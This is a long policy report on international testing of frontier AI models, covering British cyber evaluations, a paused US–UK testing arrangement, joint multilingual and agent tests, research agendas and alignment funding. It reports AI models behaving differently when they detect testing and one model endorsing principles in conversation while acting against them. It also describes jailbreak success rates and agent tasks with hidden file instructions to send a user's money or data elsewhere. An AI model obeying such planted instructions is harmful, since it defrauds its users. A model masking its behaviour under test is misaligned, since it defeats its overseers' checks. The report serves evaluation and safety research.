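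The test also gave outside support to OpenAI's assessment of its own product. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI's result is evidence of the second ability, but a test on a single simulated network cannot establish the first.

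OpenAI told The Guardian that after AISI's test it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk cyber requests and extra vetting for customers who want fewer restrictions. It is unclear how much of this was due to AISI, because OpenAI's own evaluations had already raised the possibility of a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in a test of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but 8.5% of the requests still got through, so an attacker who can keep trying may eventually succeed.

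AISI plans to run Zero Energy on other companies' models. Until it does, nobody can use this test to compare Anthropic's or Google's best models with OpenAI's.

### Earlier American limits on foreign access

The September request followed a summer in which the American government became steadily more involved in deciding who could use new models. In June, the Commerce Department banned foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off all its customers to comply. Two weeks into the ban, the department let Anthropic supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms, according to *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report carried in the South China Morning Post. Those firms regained access a few days before anyone abroad.

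In July, CNBC reported that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could have early access to the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen these themselves, through partner programmes called Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The report, republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two unnamed people and also said that the administration had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, notes that the White House calls participation voluntary.

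Both accounts could be accurate, since the June ban had given companies reason to treat a request as an instruction. By July, an agreement with a developer may therefore no longer have guaranteed AISI early access, even though no rule had changed.

### The request to hold models back from AISI

The first public sign of trouble was the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 without British testing, which Jones (2026) reported on 9 September in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. Anthropic announced that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the American government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

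On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to AISI, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

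A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners. The official said the government wanted to go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model. AISI had tested earlier American models before their release. If the policy already existed then, it must have left both governments time to test, so in September the White House may have changed how strictly it applied the policy.

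On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to the Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reuters saw the change as a softer American position on international safety work. Neither the White House nor the companies immediately commented, so the reason for the reversal remains unclear. It is also unclear whether American agencies still expect to see each model first.

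The interruption is usually given as 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI lost access for longer, because by 9 September, more than a month before the reversal, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without giving it early access. The test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November confirms that AISI again had early access to at least one developer's models.

### What each side lost

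AISI missed the chance to examine Mythos 5.1 before its release and, if the reports are right, three other models as well. It could study models on general sale through a public account, but only after customers had them and only with safeguards in place. Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale, so AISI did not have that option.

The institute also became a less dependable partner for its own government and a less certain place to work. Its website still offers recruits "priority access to top models", but that access now depends on decisions in Washington. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help set standards for private testing firms and research ways to verify what AI agents do.

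The American loss is harder to see, because nobody knows what AISI would have found. Anthropic and OpenAI went without a free outside check on several launches. The American government went without a second opinion from a better-funded institute while CAISI was short of staff. American agencies still had their own tests, which may or may not have checked for the same problems.

The interruption may also have hurt the United States diplomatically. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported that as the White House backed down, the British government was preparing to push for tougher AI security measures and call for international regulation. The timing does not show that the interruption caused this, but a government that has lost voluntary access has a stronger reason to want binding rules, which the Trump administration opposes.

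A matching American benefit is hard to find. The White House may have gained some time to repair American systems before more people could use Mythos 5.1, but it has not said what agencies did with that time.

### The argument for American review first

A model that can break into well-defended networks endangers anyone who has not yet fixed the flaws it can find. Zero Energy is the best public evidence for this concern. If a new model finds weaknesses in the software that runs American banks or power grids, the banks and grid owners need time to fix them before more people can use the model. The June order rests on the same reasoning. In July the White House set up a clearinghouse with private companies to deal with cyber vulnerabilities, so it has a place to send the flaws found in early testing.

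Each additional organisation with access also adds some risk. AISI's testers use models without safeguards, so an intruder who got into their accounts would have a more dangerous tool than an ordinary customer has. American agencies might reasonably want to know how dangerous a model is before deciding who else may use the version without safeguards.

This reasoning is strongest for a model like Mythos 5.1, which the developer is keeping from the general public, and much weaker for one about to go on sale worldwide. Once Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol is on sale, attackers can subscribe to it, so withholding the model from AISI does little to protect American networks. The official reason, as reported, concerned the state of American systems and included no claim that AISI had leaked or mishandled a model.

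### The argument for a second tester

A second tester is valuable to the extent that it looks in different places from the first. Suppose a model has 100 serious flaws and each of two institutes would find 60. If their searches are independent, the second finds 60% of the 40 flaws that the first missed, leaving 16. If they run the same tests in the same way, the second may find nothing new, leaving all 40.

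The record from 2025 fits the first case better. CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, AISI found weaknesses in the product's biological safeguards, and OpenAI needed to repair both. The comparison is not controlled, because the two institutes had different assignments. CAISI might have found the biological weaknesses if it had looked for them, but an institute with limited staff has to choose what to look for.

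AISI's tests can also help protect other countries' systems, which American review is not designed to do. When AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their defences. British hospitals and banks need such warnings as much as American ones do, and the British government can warn them sooner if its testers have seen the model before release. American companies operating in Britain also benefit.

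Most of the disagreement is about timing, because American agencies can test first without excluding AISI. The June order allows the agencies up to 30 days, and AISI completed its Zero Energy runs on GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. If the agencies spent the first two weeks looking for urgent dangers, AISI could start in the third week and still report within the 30 days. A developer could plan a launch around that schedule, but not around the September request, which made AISI wait for an American review whose rules are still secret.

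## Joint tests and common methods in the International Network

Two institutes can test the same model and report different results because they worded the tasks differently, or because one allowed more attempts or marked the answers more strictly. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on such differences so that one government can use another's results. Its ten members have published three joint tests and one guidance document.

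### The network's members and powers

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The American centre founded it, according to NIST. Its members are nine countries and the European Union.

The members confirmed the present name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became the network's coordinator. The UK government press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the new name as a sign of changing priorities and of the need for measurement to keep pace with the technology. As coordinator for 2026, AISI leads the writing of common guidance.

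The network has no authority over developers. The EU AI Office has its own legal powers but does not share them with the other members. Days after the network's first meeting, Hersey (2024) noted in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that Britain seemed to be leaning against requiring developers to submit models for testing. The joint tests have mostly used open-weight models, which members can test without the developer's permission.

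### The first joint test

In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) explained that they chose old and fairly easy benchmarks because they wanted to learn how to test together. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text does not answer, to see whether the model invents an answer.

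| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both teams put the same eight worked examples in their prompts. The teams exchanged code and logs and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text differently, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. A model gets no credit for a correct answer if the program fails to recognise it or if the model reaches the limit just before giving it. After the correction, the highest and lowest scores were 1.6 points apart.

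The teams deliberately produced the SQuAD gap by writing different prompts. The British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, and Singapore added four examples. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining its instructions for this benchmark. Its F1 score, which falls when answers are incomplete or include incorrect material, was 9.4 points above the British one. Both results are useful because the British score is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score is closer to what a determined user could get, which matters more when the ability is dangerous.

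The American team also ran a test in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had used English worked examples for every language, which may have lowered the scores in the others. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### The second test: ten languages

The network published its second exercise in February 2025. Singapore led the multilingual part with Japan and ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a full set of 699 prompts, though some languages had only part of it. The prompts sought help with crimes, private information or copyright violations, or tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Another model judged whether each answer was acceptable,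 and people in the member institutes checked its judgments.

On average, human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, and the safeguards were weakest against attempts to trick the model. In Japan's own analysis, such attempts succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

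The automated judge was less reliable than these averages suggest. It disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Often the model opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In one set of 800 Japanese answers, human reviewers found 111 unacceptable. The automated judge caught 52 of them, fewer than half.

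Human review also had problems. French and English reviewers disagreed about similar answers on disabling copyright protection because they differed on how much detail counts as usable instructions. Canadian reviewers found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for a copyright violation in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired. Reviewers could also see the automated verdicts while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree.

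AISI ran a separate cyber test using its Inspect software. Inspect handles the parts of an evaluation that each institute would otherwise have to program itself, such as sending tasks to a model, giving it tools, dealing with errors and recording what happened. An evaluator can replace the model or the grader without changing the rest. Singapore's Moonshot does a similar job, and the network had used both in its first exercise. This time the members agreed on the cyber prompts in advance, which saved them time reconciling results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

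### The third test: AI agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Every member except the United States took part, nine in all. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with 156 tasks in each.

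Some tasks were direct requests for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests in which a file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to someone else. A third group contained a trap, such as a password in the text that the agent had to post online. On average across the languages, the larger model passed 46% of tasks and the smaller one 23%.

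These figures reflect competence as well as safety. An agent also failed if it tried a harmless task but could not finish it, which happened in about 30% of harmless tasks in English. In Farsi, incompetence sometimes made a model look safer. The smaller model seemed better at resisting hidden instructions in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian reviewers suspected that it was just worse at following them. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

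For this exercise Singapore kept the automated verdicts off the reviewers' main worksheet. The two judge models disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Disagreement was greatest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. These rates were higher than in the second exercise, but the tasks were also harder to judge.

AISI led the cyber part. It was one of three members that ran the models, along with Australia and the EU AI Office, whose role the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes. They gave two open-weight models 119 hacking tasks from two benchmarks, usually with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one comparison, the better model, Model E, succeeded in about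 68% of attempts on the easier benchmark and 11% on the harder one. Doubling the amount of text the models could process produced almost no extra successes. Making the output more random lowered Model E's success rate but hardly affected Model F's. (The published summaries have the two models the wrong way round on this point.)

Flaws in the tests caused some of the failures. One task named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test environment could not reach, and neither model solved it. An institute that repaired these tasks might report a higher score for the same model.

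### Who does the testing

Only some members have run models in the joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) classifies every member's role in the three exercises and finds that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. Canada translated, reviewed and analysed results. There is no record of either Kenya or Canada running a model, and the published records do not show whether they chose these roles or lacked the resources for others. If they lacked the resources, common methods alone would not let them check an American or British result.

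The United States helped lead the first exercise, contributed to the analysis in the second and was absent from the third, although the third used CAISI's version of the harder cyber benchmark. Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise, so the network seems to have moved from joint tests to written guidance.

### The San Diego consensus

CAISI hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego, and the network published the results in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement:

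- Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they design or run it.
- They should describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should match the conditions to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its likely performance in ordinary use.
- They should check quality throughout, for example by reading transcripts.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
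- They should make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- They should state the uncertainty and make the test conditions realistic.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

Several of these points match lessons from the joint tests. The members left five questions open. They had not settled whether every evaluation needs a risk model, meaning an account of how the measured ability could lead to real harm, and they disagreed about how flexible report templates should be. They also had not settled what to prioritise with limited resources, how much to publish, or how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it.

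By July 2026 three members had published papers on these last questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France advises starting from the decision the results will inform and running light tests first. Canada favours as much openness as possible, while withholding material such as test questions on chemical or biological weapons. Singapore's paper covers complete systems and explains how to build realistic test environments.

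### One evaluation, step by step

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. It covers tests scored by a program or another model. The document is mainly about measuring ability and is meant for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks.

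Suppose a government team wants to know whether a new model can spot security flaws in short pieces of code. The team first writes down why it is asking, perhaps to decide whether officials should use the model to review software. It then defines the ability precisely, so that finding a flaw counts but repairing or exploiting one does not.

The team next looks for a suitable benchmark and reads some of its tasks. It rejects benchmarks that are too easy to distinguish between the best models. It also checks whether the model may have seen the answers in training, and whether there are human scores for comparison.

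Suppose the chosen benchmark has 200 tasks. The team might use four to explore how the model behaves, 146 to improve the prompts and settings, and 50 for the final test. It must not look at the final 50 while making improvements, because it could then tailor the prompts to those tasks and overstate the model's ability. The team records each change it tries, including those that did not help.

With only 50 final tasks, this split gives a score of 40% a margin of error of about 14 points either way at the 95% confidence level. The document calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more, so a team with a small benchmark may prefer a different split.

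Before the full run, the team does a small trial run to catch faults. It saves the complete logs and records the exact version of the model, the company hosting it and all the settings. If another model marks the answers, people check a sample of its marks.

The team then reads transcripts to find out why the model failed and whether its successes were real. The model may have found the answers online, refused a harmless task or behaved differently because it recognised that it was being tested. The hosting company may also have supplied a compressed version that performs worse than the original. The team can check for this by comparing early results with the developer's published scores. Finally, the team reports the score with its margin of error.

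### When two institutes get different scores

Suppose two institutes test the same model on separate random samples of 100 tasks from the same collection. One reports a success rate of 40% and the other 55%. If their governments would demand stronger safeguards once the rate reached 50%, the two results would lead to different decisions.

The institutes first need to know whether chance could explain the gap. The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary from one random sample to another. For the difference between the two scores, it is

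√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points.

The 15-point gap is a little more than twice the standard error. If the model's true success rate were the same in both tests, a gap at least this large would occur about 3 times in 100. Chance is an unlikely explanation, so the institutes should compare their methods.

The number of attempts could explain the whole gap. Suppose that in each sample the model always solves 25 tasks, never solves 45, and solves the other 30 half the time. With one attempt per task, it solves 25 + 15 = 40 on average. If it gets ten attempts per task and any success counts, it almost certainly solves all 30 uncertain tasks at least once and scores 55. This pattern is realistic, since about half of the tasks on the easier cyber benchmark in the third exercise had mixed results over ten attempts.

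Different prompts could explain much of the difference between the institutes' scores, since prompting alone produced a 9.4-point gap on SQuAD. Tools could explain it if 15 tasks required software that only one institute had installed. Hiding a tool from the agent might matter less, because agents in the third exercise often found another way to run the same commands. Grading could also explain it if the model found the flaw in 15 tasks but described it badly, because a strict grader would fail those answers and a lenient one would pass them.

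The easiest check is for each institute to regrade the other's saved answers, which requires no new runs of the model. If the gap remains, both can run the same 100 tasks, so that neither has an easier sample, and then change one setting at a time until the scores match. Both scores may turn out to be correct. In the example with repeated attempts, 40% is the chance of success on a single try, and 55% is the share of tasks that a patient attacker could eventually complete.

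### From test methods to standards

A method becomes a technical standard when a recognised standards body adopts it, usually after public consultation. The standard carries more weight once contracts or laws refer to it. The network's guidance is at an earlier stage and is voluntary, but it is already linked to both standards and law.

The best-practice document builds on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's draft US guide to automated benchmark tests, and refers readers to it for detail at most steps. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. If regulators accepted the network's account of a sound evaluation, a company might be able to use one set of tests in both the US and the EU.

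This helps explain why CAISI said in February 2026 that it would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. NIST linked the work to Lutnick's instruction to help industry develop voluntary standards, and noted that the San Diego consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. Setting standards may have strategic value, and American developers that already follow NIST's methods would also have less to change if other countries adopted them.

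National interests have little bearing on much of this work. The formula for a standard error is the same in every country. They matter more for the questions the members left open, such as how much evaluators should publish and whether each test needs an account of possible harm. The answers could determine what developers have to disclose and prove.

### Why the network dropped the word "safety"

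The new name could mean that the network has narrowed its mission. The 2025 exercises tested whether models would refuse harmful requests, commit fraud or leak private data. The first guidance under the new name leaves out tests of safeguards and most of the problems specific to testing agents. It also leaves out propensity evaluations, which measure how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. Alignment researchers need these evaluations because a highly capable model may still not do what its users intend. The guidance also presents evaluation largely as a way to build trust and encourage businesses and governments to adopt AI.

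The change could also have made the mission more achievable. The members disagree about regulation, but all ten can accept that evaluators should keep logs and report their margins of error. The new name may have made it easier for the United States to stay involved. The United States missed the third exercise, which was held under the old name, then hosted the meeting that confirmed the new one. The timing does not prove a connection, but it is consistent with an administration that rejects global governance of AI while still working with foreign institutes on technical matters.

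The network also did less than its old name implied. All three joint tests were mainly about methods, and none was designed to decide whether a model was safe to release. The new name is more accurate in that respect. But the earlier exercises did examine harmful behaviour, and the network has published no joint test since. Its members plan to emphasise agents in their next guidance. If that guidance covers how agents behave as well as what they can do, it will be harder to argue that the network's mission has narrowed.

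## Agreeing on research priorities and paying for the work

Research to make future AI models safer can take years, and countries that want to divide up the work need some agreement on what scientists already know and what they should study next. The International AI Safety Report summarizes existing knowledge and the Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities, but neither provides funding. Britain leads the largest international fund for alignment research, and American companies supply part of its budget.

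### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well the available safeguards work. The governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit asked for it, and the second full edition came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report. The British government commissioned it and AISI provides the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

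Governments take part in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) by nominating advisers. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated one member of its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed to the report and had full discretion over its content, so a government could comment on a draft but could not remove a finding. The report also lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as reviewers.

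The 2026 edition concluded that current ways of managing AI risk are "improving but insufficient". One problem is that some models behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, which makes their risks hard to estimate. The report recommends several layers of protection, so that one can catch a failure that another misses. Developers would test models before release, monitor them afterwards and track incidents. Governments would also strengthen defences outside the models, for example by making the materials for a biological weapon harder to obtain. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but the frameworks differ in the risks they cover.

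The United States did not back this edition, although the Commerce Department's name was on the previous one. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on drafts and then declined to sign. The department did not explain why, so it is unclear whether officials objected to the findings or to international statements in general. The refusal probably changed little in the text, since American companies still reviewed it. It may matter more in Washington, where officials now have less reason to treat the report as a starting point they share with allies.

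The report also dates quickly. The field was moving so fast that two interim updates came out between the first and second editions. The February 2026 edition came out before Claude Mythos Preview and well before AISI's hardest network test, so its account of cyber risks is already out of date.

### The UN panel and the American vote

The UN General Assembly created a second scientific review, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote and lost it by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United States called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. An Associated Press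 report in Newsday said that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did China and Russia.

The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and two of them came from the United States despite the vote, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Bengio is a co-chair, which ties the panel to the Safety Report but also makes the two reviews less independent of each other than they look.

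The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects the report covers, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety. This range is much wider than the Safety Report's. It suits governments that worry mainly about being left behind by AI, but is less useful to someone choosing between two alignment projects. The panel also noted that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act, a difficulty that affects all such reviews.

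### The Singapore Consensus in 2025 and 2026

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) lists technical research priorities. For the first edition, a committee of eight scientists, including Bengio and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, drafted a text from existing research agendas, including those from AISI, NIST, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and the committee revised it over several rounds. The contributors took part as individuals, and the document binds no government or company.

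It divides the research into three areas:

- Risk assessment covers ways to measure how likely and how severe a harm is, including tests of dangerous abilities and secure arrangements for outside auditors.
- Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it that way and check the result.
- Control covers monitoring a system after its release and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is broader than AISI's use of the word.

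Singapore held a second meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, and published a new edition in July. The steering committee had grown to 14 members, five of whom worked at Chinese organisations. Staff from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei contributed for the first time, alongside people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. British, Japanese, South Korean and EU officials contributed to both editions, but neither edition lists anyone from the American testing centre as a contributor.

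The biggest change in content was a fourth area, societal resilience, which had been a short part of the control section in 2025. It covers how society prepares for and recovers from failures and misuse, for instance by patching software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA. It became a separate area because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. A new companion report on AI agents lists ten principles for managing their risks, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

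Three other topics became more urgent in the new edition. Misuse had grown, especially in cyberattacks and sexual abuse images. Open-weight models had come within an estimated 3 to 12 months of the best closed ones. Some models could now detect when they were being tested, and in at least one outside evaluation of an Anthropic model, this kept the testers from drawing reliable conclusions about the model's alignment.

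Both editions mark some topics as "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by working together. The comparison they use is with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share information on aviation safety. The examples include:

- risk thresholds, which define how dangerous an ability must be before a developer has to act;
- methods for evaluating risks;
- standards for managing risks;
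- some ways of verifying that a company or country is keeping a commitment.

The 2026 edition adds that managing the misuse of open-weight models is a shared international interest, because their risks cross borders.

The document's breadth limits its use as a guide to spending. The 2026 edition sorts its priorities into seven policy areas, each with several lines of research, and does not rank the areas. A funder could use it to justify almost any serious safety project. Its main value may be that it shows researchers from American and Chinese companies can endorse the same list of problems.

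### Who pays for the Alignment Project

AISI leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment and control research that opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the White House had called for similar funding a week earlier. By February 2026 new partners had added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, or about $36.3 million according to GovConExec.

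OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft joined at the same time. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the American philanthropy Schmidt Sciences had backed the project from the start. The other public partners include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes and two British research funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The US government is not a partner.

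Researchers can receive computing resources as well as cash. In *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government announced up to £5 million in AWS cloud credits. University groups often need cloud credits more than money for salaries, because training a large model many times can cost more than the people running the experiment. The project also offers advice from the institute's researchers, and private funders may invest in companies that work on alignment.

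Taking money from AI companies has a drawback, since some of the research may find fault with their methods. OpenAI is a large donor, and one of its board members, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the project's advisory board. Each funder may also score applications by its own criteria. However, AISI runs the selection, and the money comes from governments and several competing companies, so no single company can easily steer the whole project. A company that wanted to avoid awkward findings could instead spend the money on its own laboratory and keep the results private.

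### How the project chose 60 grants

Any university, company, nonprofit or independent team worldwide could apply, subject to background checks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* describes a two-stage process. In the first stage, applicants sent a short proposal by 10 September 2025. The institute judged it on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and whether the team could deliver the work with the resources it requested.

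Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full application with the help of a "research sponsor", an expert who worked with them on the plan and the budget. A panel that did not include the sponsors assessed the final versions. Sponsors give newcomers from fields such as economics a better chance, because a good idea can still succeed after a weak first draft. The separate panel guards against sponsors favouring the applicants they have helped.

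| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Applications | More than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries |
| Shortlisted | 101 |
| Funded | 60, in 8 countries |

About one application in 13 succeeded, but more than half of those shortlisted did, so most rejections came at the first stage. AISI's schedule allowed just one week between the deadline and the first results. If AISI kept to that schedule, its staff had little time to assess each of the 800 proposals.

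Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. An even split of £27 million among 60 projects would give each £450,000. Most projects were to last between six months and two years. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report their progress. This protects public money, but covering a month of salaries first is harder for a small nonprofit than for a large university.

The recipients include several prominent American researchers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three projects, two of them led from American universities:

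- Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. One of their questions is how a system's behaviour changes if its designers make it forget certain things.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.
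- LawZero, a Canadian nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. (Bengio is also on the project's advisory board.)

In Germany, the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen received two years of funding for five researchers to study how models detect that they are being tested, and it plans to release its results openly. Both the 2026 Safety Report and the second Singapore Consensus treat this as an important problem. Applications for the grant closed months before either came out, so neither can have prompted it. Researchers seem to have reached the same view of what was urgent at about the same time.

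The project's future is uncertain. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round of funding for that summer. By August the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. Research groups that had hired people in the hope of a second grant would have had to find other funding.

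### From the call to a result

One of the project's first published results, from the London nonprofit Arcadia Impact, concerns alignment midtraining. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, then on examples of the behaviour they want, but the examples cannot cover every situation the model will meet. Midtraining adds a stage in between, in which the model trains on documents that describe the principles it should follow, in the hope that it will apply them in situations the examples leave out.

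To test this, Baines, Bostock and colleagues invented a task in which a model chooses one of five ships for a trading run (*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, 2026). They trained one version of the model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice, so the examples alone could not show which motive was right.

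The documents had an effect, but a fragile one. When the researchers gave the charter version cases where the two motives conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a tester who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

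Another experiment tested two rules that appeared in the documents but not in the later examples. One model followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that had never been trained on the charter. For a second model, the gain was smaller, from 26% to 37%. The researchers concluded that midtraining helps when the later examples are complete and correct, but does not make up for gaps or small mistakes in them.

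The task is artificial, and the authors accept that AI companies may use better versions of the technique. The result is still useful to American developers, who get a detailed warning about a prominent method without paying for all of the work. The study needed open-weight models because midtraining changes a model's weights, and the main experiments used two from Google and one from a Chinese company.

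The paper appeared in September 2026, about 14 months after the call opened. That is quick for publicly funded research, but several generations of frontier models came out in the same period. The Alignment Project deserves only part of the credit, because Coefficient Giving, an American foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, also supported the work.

### Public and private funding compared

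Other programmes are harder to compare because some figures cover only research grants, while others cover the whole cost of an institute. The table gives each sum in US dollars, converted at roughly the exchange rate at the time.

| Funder and programme | Amount (US$) | Date | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Alignment Project | 36.3 million | February 2026 | 60 alignment and control projects; includes money from companies, foundations and other governments |
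| UK: AISI Challenge Fund | Up to about 260,000 per project | March 2025 | Research on AI security and misuse |
| UK: ARIA, Safeguarded AI | About 75 million over several years | 2024 | Mathematical guarantees about AI systems |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | About 36 million over five years | November 2024 | The institute and its research |
| EU: AI Office safety tender | About 10 million | 2025 | Technical help with evaluating risks |
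| Japan: AI Safety Institute | No separate figure | 2024 | Part of a larger public agency |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | No separate figure | 2024 | Part of a state-funded laboratory |
| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | About 36 million | 2022 | The host centre, whose work goes beyond AI safety |
| US: CAISSI | 10 million a year | November 2026 | Testing, guidance and standards |
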